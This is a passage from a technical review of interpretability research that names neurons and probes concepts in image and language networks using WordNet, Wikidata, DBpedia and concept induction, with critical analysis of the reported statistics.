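The same symmetry arises when researchers name the units in a finished network instead of training a network to obey rules. Even if their names satisfied every rule in an ontology, another set of names might too. Checking names against the ontology can therefore show that a set is wrong, but not that it is correct.

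### Hierarchies in sparse autoencoder features

Structural matching also requires the network to have relations like those in the graph. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested this in June 2026 for autoencoders trained on visual data. They did not compare the features with WordNet or any other reference hierarchy. They instead measured whether features that supposedly formed parents and children behaved that way. If "tennis racket" is a child of "tennis", for example, any image that activates the first should also activate the second. For a parent $p$ and child $c$, they score this as

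$$P(p \text{ is active} \mid c \text{ is active})$$

If "tennis racket" is active in 100 images and "tennis" is active in 60 of those, the score is 0.6. Other measures check whether the images that activate a parent are more varied than those that activate its child, whether a parent's children resemble one another, and whether parent and child activations rise together.

Grandien and colleagues conclude that the features provide a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that good hierarchical structure remains hard to achieve. A major cause of this difficulty is feature absorption, in which a specific feature comes to represent what a general one should. For example, the "tennis" feature might switch off in pictures of rackets, or weaken as the racket feature grows stronger. The usual training objective makes this likely because it penalises every active feature. If one feature can represent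 both the racket and its connection with tennis, activating a second only adds to the penalty.

Absorption is a serious problem for matching by structure. In WordNet, every dog is an animal, but if an "animal" feature switches off for dogs, the two concepts will appear mutually exclusive in the activations. A researcher could then assign the wrong name even if every concept had a unique position in the taxonomy. The tests need no concept labels because they use only activations and image embeddings. But they also supply no names, so a set of features could pass them all without anyone knowing what the features represent.

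### Grouping units with WordNet

Graph relations are more clearly useful once labelled images have connected some concepts to units. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu link Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings in a hierarchy. They create a mask for a general concept by combining the masks of its subclasses. If annotators outlined dogs and cats, for instance, the combined outlines form a mask for "animal". This raised the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177 without new annotation, but the method still depends on people having outlined the specific objects pixel by pixel. The "animal" mask also leaves out any animal that nobody outlined.

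Besides IoU, Massidda and Bacciu use the share of a concept's pixels that a unit's mask covers:

$$\sigma_L = \frac{\sum_x |L_c(x) \cap M(x)|}{\sum_x |L_c(x)|}$$

The coverage score can reveal several concepts for one unit, but it ignores how much of the unit's mask lies outside the concept's region. The choice of score affects the name a unit receives. For one unit in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, IoU ranked "house" first with 0.098, while the coverage score ranked "bandstand" first with 0.631.

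They then connect units in successive parts of the network if the units' concepts are similar enough in WordNet, and call a chain of these connections a circuit. One circuit in AlexNet contained 27 units for six clothing concepts, including "shirt", "sweater" and "trouser". Switching off all 27 reduced how often the network's top five guesses included the right scene, by 8 percentage points for clothing stores and 5 for dressing rooms. Accuracy fell much for only a few types of scene, most of them obviously connected with clothing.

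As a control, Massidda and Bacciu switched off only the units for "jersey", the circuit's most common concept. This reduced accuracy on clothing stores by 5 points, and the five most affected scenes also included hardware stores and castles. Switching off the larger group had a stronger and more coherent effect, but that group also contained more units. A comparison with 27 clothing units chosen without WordNet would show more clearly whether the graph improved the grouping.

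## Naming neurons by logical reasoning over a class hierarchy

Relations alone leave too many possible names, so Hitzler's group starts with images whose contents people have already listed. The class hierarchy then helps to describe what the images that activate a neuron have in common. The group uses concept induction, the logical search from the 2017 experiments. In those experiments, they compared two sets of pictures grouped by scene, such as warehouses and workrooms. In the later work, they compare pictures that activate a neuron strongly with pictures that barely activate it.

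### Concept induction and coverage

A concept induction program receives positive examples, which form the set $P$, and negative examples, which form the set $N$. It also receives a knowledge base $K$, which combines the ontology with facts about each example. The program looks for a class expression $E$, which is a class or a logical combination of classes, such that

$$K \models E(p) \text{ for all } p \in P \qquad\qquad K \not\models E(n) \text{ for all } n \in N$$

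The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". The knowledge base must imply that every positive example belongs to $E$, but for a negative example it only needs to not imply this. If an annotator overlooked a car in a negative image, the program therefore treats the image as having no car.

Perfect separation is often impossible, so the program also returns approximate answers with scores. Dalal and colleagues use a score called coverage, the share of all examples that $E$ puts on the correct side:

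$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

For a small made-up case, suppose three images activate a neuron strongly and five barely activate it:

| Set | Objects listed in each image |
|---|---|
| Positive | (car, road), (bus, road), (car) |
| Negative | (road, tree), (boat), (sofa), (bed), (lamp) |

The hierarchy adds that cars and buses are motor vehicles, and that motor vehicles and boats are vehicles. Some candidate expressions then score as follows:

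| Expression | Positives included | Negatives excluded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 |
| Car | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0.875 |
| Vehicle | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.875 |
| Motor vehicle | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Umbrella | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0.625 |

"Motor vehicle" scores highest even though no annotator wrote it, which is the benefit of a hierarchy. The last row shows a weakness of the score. None of the images contains an umbrella, but "umbrella" still gets 0.625 for excluding all the negatives. With 5 positives and 995 negatives, it would get 0.995. This matters because positive sets in the neuron studies tend to be much smaller than negative sets. One remedy would be to average the share of positives included and the share of negatives excluded. "Umbrella" would then score 0.5 however many negatives there were.

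The search takes a lot of computation because classes can combine in a huge number of ways, so the group replaced DL-Learner with ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals). In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) report that ECII is one to two orders of magnitude faster, with no loss of accuracy. However, Dalal and colleagues note in their study of agricultural images that ECII allows a more restricted range of expressions. Every name in the main neuron study is either a single class or two classes joined by "and".

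### From 1,370 images to 50 names

For that study, Dalal and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50V2, a convolutional image classifier, to distinguish ten types of scene in the ADE20K dataset, including bathrooms, highways, skyscrapers and streets. It classified about 86% of the validation images correctly. The network learned from the scene labels and never received the object annotations.

Dalal and colleagues examined a dense layer near the output, in which each of 64 neurons produces one number for the whole image. They chose a late layer because early ones tend to respond to lines and textures, which a hierarchy of Wikipedia classes doesn't describe well. They ran 1,370 ADE20K images through the network, and 14 neurons never activated. For each of the other 50, they put images that reached at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation in a positive set and images that reached at most 20%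 in a negative set. Images in between had no influence on the neuron's name. They describe these cut-offs as their best guess.

ECII then searched for the expression with the highest coverage. For neuron 1 this was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. For neuron 49 it was "footboard, chain", meaning that an image contains both a footboard and a chain.

Each name was only a label hypothesis, so Dalal and colleagues tested it on new images. They searched Google Images for the name, collected up to about 200 of the top results, and ran 80% of them through the network. They counted the name as confirmed if at least 80% of these target images activated the neuron, regardless of how often other images did. They used the remaining 20% for a separate statistical test.

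The confirmation step used 186 images from the search for crosswalks. Of these, 165 (88.7%) activated neuron 1, compared with 28.9% of the images found by searching for other neurons' names. Most of the crosswalk images shown as failing to activate it were computer graphics, unlike the photographs in ADE20K, and one mainly showed the sky and a sign. The neuron was also activated by images from searches for "central reservation", "road, car" and "fire hydrant", among others, and Dalal and colleagues suspect that it was responding to other parts of the road.

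Neuron 1 may therefore respond to streets in general. GPT-4 proposed the name "street scene" from the same lists of objects, and 92.1% of images found under that name activated the neuron, compared with 29.9% of other images. The test thus supports both names about equally. Comparing pictures of similar streets with and without crosswalks would distinguish between them, but a web search does not provide such pairs.

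Of the 50 names, 20 passed the confirmation step. The table shows some that passed and some that failed:

| Neuron | Name | Coverage | Target images that activated it | Other images that activated it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% | yes |
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | yes |
| 0 | building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% | yes |
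| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | yes |
| 23 | fire escape | 0.996 | 61.1% | 18.3% | no |
| 28 | flooring, fluorescent tube | 1.000 | 38.3% | 33.2% | no |
| 6 | dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% | no |
| 60 | paper towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% | no |

### What counted as an activation

These percentages depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated. Dalal and colleagues specify in their table captions that an image must take the neuron above 80% of its maximum, but in the running text they say only that the image activates the neuron.

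The caption appears to be wrong. In the 2026 journal version, Dalal and colleagues print the same two figures for neuron 43, 95.541% and 84.973%, in columns for any activation above zero. The next column shows that only 58.0% of the other images exceeded 20% of the maximum, so 84.973% cannot have exceeded 80%. The medians in the statistical test also fit this reading. The median activation for the other images is zero for every confirmed neuron that fewer than half of them activated, and above zero for the rest.

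A confirmed name therefore means at least 80% of the search results produced some activation, even a weak one. This test is much easier to pass than the captions suggest, because a neuron that responds slightly to almost any picture would pass under almost any name. But the high rates for other images also look less damaging, because many of those activations may be weak.

### Names that are confirmed but not specific

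Neuron 43 shows both effects. It was named "central reservation", the strip that separates the two directions of traffic on a large road. Nearly all images found under that name activated the neuron, but so did 85% of images found under other names, such as "saucepan" and "wardrobe". Of the 20 confirmed neurons, 13 activated for more than half of the images found under other names. Neuron 23 was not confirmed, although "fire escape" images activated it more than three times as often as other images did.

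The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the images by how strongly they activate a neuron, to determine whether the target images rank higher than chance would explain. Dalal and colleagues ran it on the images they had held back. For neuron 1, these included 47 crosswalk images with a median activation of 4.13, compared with 0 for the other images. Neuron 43 also passed easily, with a median of 8.08 for its target images and 3.60 for the others. It responds to most images, but considerably more strongly to the ones found under its name.

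Of the 20 confirmed neurons, 19 passed. The exception was neuron 0, named "building", which activated for 81% of the target images and 73% of the others. Two of the 19 share the name "skyscraper", so the study validated 18 different names. A standard correction for running 20 tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, and neurons 18 ("slope") and 49 ("footboard, chain") would then fail too.

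Passing shows that the name has some association with the neuron, but does not establish that an activation indicates the concept. In the held-back set, 43 of the 47 crosswalk images activated neuron 1, but so did roughly 193 of the 666 others, so fewer than one in five of the images that activated it came from the crosswalk search. The true share of crosswalk images could be higher, because some of the others may also have shown crosswalks, which nobody removed from the results for "road".

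### Why coverage says little about new images

Coverage barely indicated which names would be confirmed. It averaged about 0.99 both for the 20 confirmed names and for the 30 that failed. The name for neuron 60 had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 target images activated the neuron. For 11 of the 50 neurons, images found under the name activated the neuron less often than other images did. The runner-up names show the same problem. ECII's third choice for neuron 1, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993, only 0.001 below "crosswalk", but just 48% of the images found under that name activated the neuron.

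In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the procedure with other scenes and found even sharper contrasts between coverage and activation. "Mousepad and speaker" had perfect coverage (1.000), but none of the images found under that name activated the neuron. "Mountain" had a coverage of only 0.800 for one neuron, yet 98.75% of the images found under that name activated it.

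The formula explains part of this. When negatives greatly outnumber positives, any rare combination of objects gets a high score because it is absent from nearly all the negatives. With at most 1,370 images, a coverage of 0.999 allows no more than two errors, so if a neuron has only one or two positive images, an expression could reach that score without matching any of them. Even when the expression matches the positives, a couple of images will share many objects by coincidence. Coverage can therefore suggest a name, but only new images can provide evidence that the name is right.

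### Error margins

The group recognised that a neuron can respond to most pictures of a concept and still be a poor indicator of it. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, distinguish recall, the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, from precision, the share of activating images that have the concept. They propose attaching an error margin to each name. This is the percentage of images without the concept that activate the neuron beyond a certain strength. For neuron 43, the error margin falls quickly as the threshold rises:

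| Threshold, as a share of the neuron's maximum | Other images above it |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85.0% |
| Above 20% | 58.0% |
| Above 40% | 19.7% |
| Above 60% | 2.9% |

A strong activation is more informative than a weak one, but a higher threshold also excludes some pictures that show central reservations. The table of results gives the rate for target images only at the lowest threshold, so readers cannot tell how many pictures of central reservations neuron 43 would miss at 60%.

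A more serious problem is how Dalal and colleagues interpret the margin. Neuron 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum for 12.4% of images found under names other than "buffet". They infer that when the neuron does so on a new image, it has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of non-buffet images that activate the neuron, whereas the chance of a mistake is the share of activating images that show no buffet. Let $f$ be the error margin, $r$ the recall, and $\pi$ the share of all images that contain the concept. The chance that an activation is wrong is

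$$P(\text{no concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + r\pi}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet, and all 100 activate the neuron. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 images also activate it, so 1,225 of 1,325 detections, or 92%, are wrong. The share of wrong detections would stay within the stated limit of 12.4% only if at least 47% of all images showed buffets, even if the neuron detected every buffet.

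The error margins also need to hold for images from another source. Dalal and colleagues returned to ADE20K to test this, but found its object annotations too incomplete, so they paid crowd workers to add missing labels to 1,050 images. They then compared the rates on ADE20K with those from Google for 33 concepts at four thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the ADE20K rate was lower for 28 of the 33 concepts, so the Google figures were mostly conservative. At the 60% threshold, where the margins look best, the ADE20K rate was higher for 18 of the 33. Some rates were much higher on ADE20K than on Google, such as 25.8% against 12.4% for "buffet" at the 20% threshold and 9.8% against 1.5% for "crosswalk" at the 40% threshold.

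The statistical analysis obscures some of this. Dalal and colleagues wanted to show that ADE20K rates were no higher than Google's, yet they list "crosswalk" at the 40% threshold as confirmed even though its ADE20K rate was more than six times its Google rate. They then ran a second test only on the concepts that had passed the first. They describe its results as significant at every threshold, but the journal version gives a p-value of 0.058 for the 60% threshold, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

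The differences probably arise partly because an error margin depends on what the other images show. A neuron that responds to streets will look more specific if most of the other images show soap dispensers and saucepans than if many of them show roads. A user would therefore have to measure the margin again for images of a different kind.

Combining neurons improved specificity more convincingly. ECII had associated four neurons with skyscrapers, and requiring several of them to be active at once gave these rates:

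| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

With three neurons, the rate for other images falls by nearly half, while recall falls by only 4 percentage points. This fits the authors' view that the network distributes information over groups of neurons, in which case a single neuron may be the wrong thing to name.

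Another test by Dalal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For each of the 69 concepts that ECII had proposed, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from all 64 activations at once. The linear version, which yields a concept activation vector, averaged 91.5% accuracy on new images. Accuracy was 91.7% for "paper towels", part of the failed name for neuron 60. However, only one of the 69 concepts fell below 80%, so this test does little to show which names suit a neuron. A classifier could also succeed by recognising the kind of room where paper towels usually appear.

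### Replications with other scenes and sounds

Akkamahadevi and colleagues automated the procedure and trained new networks on five sets of ADE20K scenes. Their test for each neuron used only 20 held-out target images.

| Scenes in the training set | Names that passed both steps |
|---|---|
| The original ten | 15 |
| Ten others, mostly interiors | 17 |
| Ten more, including beaches and castles | 15 |
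| All 30 | 19 |
| The same 30 plus 20 more | 7 |

In the original study, 19 neurons passed, so the method works repeatedly, though less well with 50 scene types. Akkamahadevi and colleagues suggest that the new categories had too few images and that neurons may have responded to several categories at once. The names did not recur at the same positions. Neuron 22 went from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus" when they retrained on the original scenes. This is unsurprising, because training starts from random values and nothing ties neuron 22 in one network to neuron 22 in another.

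The second row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because ten of its 17 names are "mountain". Of the ten scene types, only snowy mountains were outdoors, and the rest were interiors such as attics, corridors and offices. A neuron that helped to recognise the snowy mountain scenes would respond to mountains, but it might respond just as well to open sky or to landscapes in general. The comparison images came mostly from searches for indoor objects, so they could not show whether the neuron was specific to mountains.

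Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, changed the dataset and the network. They used ten scene types from SUN2012, which is also annotated, and an InceptionV3 classifier with about 93% validation accuracy. Of the classifier's 64 dense-layer neurons, 32 passed the confirmation step and 29 of those passed the Mann-Whitney test, compared with 20 and 19 in the original study.

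Here too, some names closely follow the scene types. Six of the 29 neurons are named "snowy mountain", and the network had learned to recognise a category called "mountain snowy". There are 23 distinct names in total. More encouragingly, one neuron was again named "crosswalk", a name no scene type shares, and 81% of target images activated it, compared with 23% of others. These rates are close to those for neuron 1 in the original study, despite a different architecture and different training images. But the name "broccoli, cheese" also passed with a very small p-value. A network trained on rooms, roads and buildings is unlikely to develop a detector for that combination, so the neuron may respond to something that pictures of food share with kitchens or dining rooms.

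*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) extends concept induction from images to networks that classify music by genre or instrument, using DL-Learner and an ontology of acoustic tags. A sample activates a neuron only if the neuron's response reaches 60% of its maximum on the validation samples, which is a much stricter criterion than any response above zero. A name passes if at least half of the target samples activate the neuron. The test needs no web search because the induced expression divides the new recordings into targets and others, but this works only if those recordings already have tags.

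### Where the human labels enter

The method requires less annotation than Network Dissection because Dalal and colleagues needed lists of objects instead of outlines, and for just 1,370 images. But without the lists, ECII would have had two sets of image files and no facts about what they showed. It could propose "crosswalk" for neuron 1 because people had recorded crosswalks in ADE20K images.

The names also seem to come mostly from the annotations rather than the class hierarchy. Nearly all are ordinary words for visible things, such as "road", "saucepan" and "left foot". In the warehouse experiments, the ontology supplied "transitway", a concept missing from the object lists, but few of the neuron names are of that kind. Running the same search on the object lists without the 2 million classes would show how much the hierarchy contributes.

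People also linked names to test images, though less directly, through the text that accompanies pictures on the web. Dalal and colleagues treated every Google result as an example of the concept, so a name could fail because the search returned the wrong images. A search for "slope" might return graphs from a mathematics lesson, and a result for "lid, soap dispenser" might not show both objects. The crowd workers checked ADE20K images, but not the Google results used to decide which names to confirm.

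The method needs labelled images, although Dalal and colleagues call it "zero-shot", a term that in machine learning usually means performing a task without labelled training examples for it. The term is reasonable in the sense that the method explains an existing network without modifying it, and nobody has to train a crosswalk detector before ECII can suggest "crosswalk". But the title of the 2024 paper refers to the value of labelled data, and in the journal version Dalal and colleagues list the dependence on object annotations as a drawback. They point out that CLIP-Dissect, which names neurons with an image-text model, works on any set of images without such annotations. Their later agricultural study gives ECII measured image properties instead of object lists.

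## Letting the graph choose the example images

Dalal and colleagues started with a neuron and looked for a concept that fitted it. A researcher can also start with a concept in the graph, collect examples of it, and use a probe to test whether a network's activations distinguish them from other inputs. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the concept is present. A linear probe also yields a concept activation vector, which links the concept to a direction in the layer, though probes do not label individual neurons.

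Examples for probes usually come from labelled collections such as Broden. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková and colleagues retrieve them through a knowledge graph instead.

### From a word to a set of examples

The user first types a word and chooses one of its meanings. For "house", the options include a building, a television drama, a genre of dance music and the United States House of Representatives. Each meaning has its own identifier in Wikidata, a collaboratively edited graph of over 100 million items. Apple the fruit is Q89, and Apple the company is Q312. The Google searches in the neuron study did not have this safeguard against ambiguous words.

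The user then looks at some examples. If they are too narrow, the user can move up the hierarchy from "house" to "building", and if they are too broad, down to "cottage" or "tree house". The hierarchy can come from any of three graphs:

- WordNet, which linguists and lexicographers curate, contains over 100,000 word meanings.
- Wikidata has about 23,000 classes and over 11,000 properties, which link items to each other and to outside sources.
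- ConceptNet records common-sense relations such as "used for" and "made of", but it is partly crowd-sourced and needs cleaning.

The experiments mainly use WordNet for the hierarchy and Wikidata for the identifiers.

The images come from Wikimedia Commons, a free media archive whose files can be tagged with the Wikidata items they depict. The program collects all images tagged with the chosen item or any of its instances or subclasses, and samples from them at random. A photograph tagged only as a tow truck can therefore serve as an example of a motor vehicle. For text, the program splits the concept's Wikipedia article into sentences and drops very short and very long ones. If too few remain, it adds sentences from articles about subclasses.

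Letting the graph choose the images can produce far more examples than a labelled dataset. Wikimedia Commons supplied 31,158 images of cats, compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a standard collection of annotated photographs. But it had only 128 images of tow trucks, and Wikipedia had 55 usable sentences about them.

### Vectors, regions and their accuracy

Let $h(x)$ be a layer's activations for input $x$. A concept activation vector $w$ classifies the input as an example of the concept if

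$$w \cdot h(x) + b > 0$$

This works only if a flat boundary separates the examples from everything else. A concept activation region allows a curved boundary. It compares the input with the training examples $x_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for an example of the concept and −1 for any other input:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, e^{-\gamma \|h(x) - h(x_i)\|^2} + b > 0$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Because nearby examples count most, red and green apples could occupy separate parts of the activation space and still belong to the same region.

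Tětková and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on two vision models, ViT and data2vec, and two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They normally used 200 examples of the concept and 200 random inputs, so guessing would be right half the time. On new Commons images, accuracy was about 80–90% in the later layers of data2vec and lower in the early layers. With only 30 or 50 examples, accuracy was low and unstable for some concepts.

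For four of five concepts, the probes were more accurate than probes trained and tested on Pascal VOC. This may be partly because Commons images are easier, if a picture tagged "cat" usually shows one cat in the middle. Random negatives also make the task easy, because a probe can tell cats from random pictures by detecting fur. The negatives would need to include animals such as dogs and rabbits to show whether the probe was making this mistake.

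A harder test was to train the probes on Commons and use them on Pascal VOC. Accuracy was 65–85% for the pretrained data2vec and 73–97% for a version fine-tuned to classify images, again in later layers. These results suggest that most of the retrieved images showed the concept.

The vectors were less stable than the accuracies. Tětková and colleagues kept the concept fixed, drew new random negatives ten times, and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was between 0.62 and 0.75 for the vision models and between 0.59 and 0.86 for the language models. The researchers call this highly robust. It is far above chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but a similarity of 0.62 still means an angle of about 52 degrees.

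Changing the source of the images mattered much more. Vectors for the same concept from Commons and from Pascal VOC had a similarity of only 0.15–0.35 in the pretrained model and 0.2–0.5 in the fine-tuned one. Two boundaries can both separate cats from other pictures while relying on different cues, such as fur for one and furniture for the other. A researcher who moves an image's activations along the "cat" vector to see how the prediction changes could therefore get different results depending on which collection the vector came from. This supports Tokas and colleagues' objection that the vector changes with the examples, and taking the examples from a graph does not remove the problem.

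### Whether the vectors follow the hierarchy

Tětková and colleagues next tested whether concepts that are close in the graph have similar vectors. They started with sport, fruit and motor vehicle, and took sub-concepts of each from two levels of WordNet. They dropped any with fewer than 50 examples, which left 109 sub-concepts for images and 101 for text.

In the main test, they drew three sub-concepts, two from one group and one from another, such as apple, orange and minivan. They then checked which two had the most similar vectors. Choosing at random would pick each pair a third of the time. The table shows how often the test picked pairs from the same group and unrelated pairs, averaged over all layers:

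| Model before fine-tuning | Sport | Fruit | Motor vehicle | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| data2vec (images) | 63% | 95% | 92% | 9% |
| ViT (images) | 55% | 87% | 91% | 13% |
| BERT (text) | 65% | 92% | 94% | 10% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 63% | 92% | 94% | 10% |

Training labels cannot fully explain why the vision models' vectors match the hierarchy. ViT may have learned the hierarchy from its labels, since it was trained on ImageNet, whose classes come from WordNet. But data2vec learned from ImageNet pictures without labels before fine-tuning, and its vectors matched the hierarchy slightly better than ViT's.

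But the groups are very different. Fruit often appears in close-up and vehicles on roads, so the vectors could separate them just by reflecting typical settings. Stricter tests would check whether the vectors distinguish fruit from vegetables, and whether they recover the levels within a group. As with the matching experiments that used no examples, there is good evidence for a coarse arrangement of concepts but little about fine distinctions.

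The retrieval method may also have helped. A search for a concept returns images of its subclasses, so a concept and its sub-concept can share training pictures. Sport had 22,558 images, so a sample of 200 would rarely overlap much with the sample for gymnastics. But "berry" had only 192, so its probe could use all of them, including any also used for a particular kind of berry. In later layers, the regions for the three main concepts often included the examples of their sub-concepts, but the same issue affects this result because the regions were partly learned from such examples.

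Sport did worst in every model. Tětková and colleagues suggest this is because it is the broadest of the three concepts, with the most branches in WordNet.

### Labels that volunteers have already written

Retrieval saves researchers a lot of annotation, but the statement that a file depicts an apple is still a label, and any mistakes by the Commons contributors who write such statements carry over to the probe. Missing statements also cause problems. If a photograph of a bicycle in front of a building is tagged only with the building's name, it won't be retrieved as an example of a bicycle and might be used as a negative example. Users can inspect the images, but Tětková and colleagues do not report how many were wrong.

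Text has looser labels. A sentence counts as an example of "apple" because it comes from the article about apples, even if it is about the history of a trade route.

Images of abstract concepts are harder to retrieve. A search for pictures that depict justice would probably return mostly statues holding scales, and a probe trained on them would detect statues. Wikipedia has plenty of text about justice, but the language-model experiments covered only the same three groups as the image experiments, so they do not show whether the method works for abstract concepts.

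For medicine, Tětková and colleagues suggest specialised graphs such as BioKG. Such a graph can supply the concepts and their relations, but the images must come from an archive whose files are already linked to the graph's entries. Where specialists have not labelled an archive, a better graph does not provide the missing examples. The concepts may still be readable in the network. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, describe a study that found concepts in a network matching those that dermatologists routinely use.

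### Classifiers for the concepts in an ontology

A probe can also supply facts to a logical reasoner. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) demonstrates this with artificial pictures of trains. Three networks had each learned from 25,000 pictures to recognise one type of train, with about 99% accuracy. An ontology defines each type by the parts of the train. For example, a train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train, and all war trains belong to type A. The networks were trained using only the type labels.

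Each of 11 concepts in the ontology had its own "mapping network", trained on the activations in the main network's final layers, roughly 10,500 numbers per picture. A mapping network had either a single neuron or three small layers. It needed 800 labelled pictures for training and 200 for validation, and was tested on another 1,000. The sets were balanced, so guessing would again give 50% accuracy.

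De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected to find only concepts relevant to the network's task, and they define relevance logically. Let $T$ be the ontology's general rules and $A$ a set of simple facts about a train $x$. A concept $C_1$ is relevant to $C_2$ if there is some $A$ for which

$$T, A \not\models C_2(x) \qquad\qquad T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\} \models C_2(x)$$

and adding $C_1(x)$ causes no contradiction. Knowing that a train has a passenger car does not make it type A. If it also has a reinforced car, the ontology implies that it is a war train and therefore type A, so having a reinforced car is relevant.

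The prediction mostly held. For each network, the four most easily detected relevant concepts reached 94% to 99.5% accuracy. Open-roofed cars are irrelevant to all three types, and the mapping networks could not detect them from any of the three networks. As a control, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained convolutional networks to find the same concepts directly in the pictures. The mapping networks usually did better, especially with few labels, so the main networks had made these concepts easier to detect than they were in the pixels.

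A reasoner then combines the detected concepts with the ontology. For example, if the mapping networks detect that a train is both long and a freight train, the reasoner can conclude that it is type B, because all long freight trains are. A justification is a minimal set of facts and rules that implies the network's answer. In tests on 1,000 pictures per network, all the justifications were correct for 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of the pictures.

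A justification counted as correct if the mapping networks had classified its concepts correctly, so it could be correct even if the network being explained had reached its answer in some other way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, and compare the justifications to the reasons people give for a choice when asked afterwards.

*Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a ready-made ontology by inducing the rules from the outputs of the mapping networks. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), a presentation of this work, shows a learned rule that type B trains are either long freight trains or passenger trains that are not empty. The original ontology omits "not empty", but the two definitions are equivalent because a passenger train always has a passenger car. Learned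 rules that used a mixture of concepts about whole trains and single wagons matched the three networks with 98.7% to 99.7% fidelity. The mapping networks still needed labelled pictures of every concept.

Those labels came with the artificial dataset. For photographs, somebody would have to label about 1,000 images for each concept, or perhaps retrieve them from Commons. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025), in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, reduced this to 200 images with the concept and 200 without it. They also note that few datasets both label the concepts and describe how they relate to the network's answers.

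### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that information about a concept can be read from a layer, but not that the network uses it. Holmberg and colleagues make a similar distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's levels of causal explanation. A network's concept representations are based on associations, which can be used to answer "What if I see?" but not "What if I do?"

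In the train experiments, for example, the mapping network could detect long trains from the type C network even though being long is irrelevant to type C, because most type C trains in the dataset are long. The 2025 experiments had a similar result for single neurons in a type A network. The 20 neurons most sensitive to "mixed train" predicted it with an average accuracy of 84%, although being a mixed train is irrelevant to type A. Every mixed train has a passenger car, which is relevant, so these neurons may have been responding to passenger cars.

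De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite checked for false cues by covering parts of the pictures with a grey square. In 94% of 1,200 such tests, they could make sense of how the mapping network's output changed. When they covered a train's only passenger car, for example, the passenger-car output fell. This is good evidence that the mapping network responds to the right part of the picture, but the main network might still not use that information to produce its answer. In later experiments, they changed the activations directly, and the type A network's answers usually changed as the ontology predicted.

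## Attaching graph facts to inputs without annotators

The probes needed labelled examples of each concept. Researchers can do without labelled examples if each input already has its own entry in a graph, or if software can measure the properties of interest.

### Looking up facts about the inputs

D'Aquin and Klochko use existing entries to measure how well a graph describes a unit. They run a whole dataset through the network and select the 20 inputs that activate the unit most and the 20 that activate it least. They collect each input's properties from the graph, following up to two edges, or hops, from its entry. For a material, one hop might lead to a chemical element it contains, and another to that element's electron affinity. If a material contains several elements, they average the values.

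Finally, d'Aquin and Klochko train a decision tree to tell the two groups apart. A decision tree is a branching series of conditions, such as whether the average electron affinity is above a certain value. Its depth is the largest number of conditions it can check before assigning an input to a group. If a shallow tree does much better than guessing, which would get half the inputs right, they treat its accuracy as a measure of how interpretable the unit is relative to the graph, and its conditions as an approximate definition of the unit.

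The training procedure selects both the properties and the thresholds, so nobody has to choose the candidate concepts. But gaps in the graph can distort the result. The procedure drops any property that is missing for more than half the inputs and replaces other missing values with zero, so a tree could separate the groups by which facts the graph lacks.

### Painters in DBpedia

To illustrate the method, d'Aquin and Klochko fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict from a painter's DBpedia biography whether any major museum exhibits the painter's work.

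A tree of depth 3 reached 92.5% accuracy for one unit. It mainly picked out painters of the socialist realism movement, and split the others by period and by whether they were connected to Romania. Another tree reached 95%, mostly by separating Italian men from Spanish painters, with further conditions on religion, region and period.

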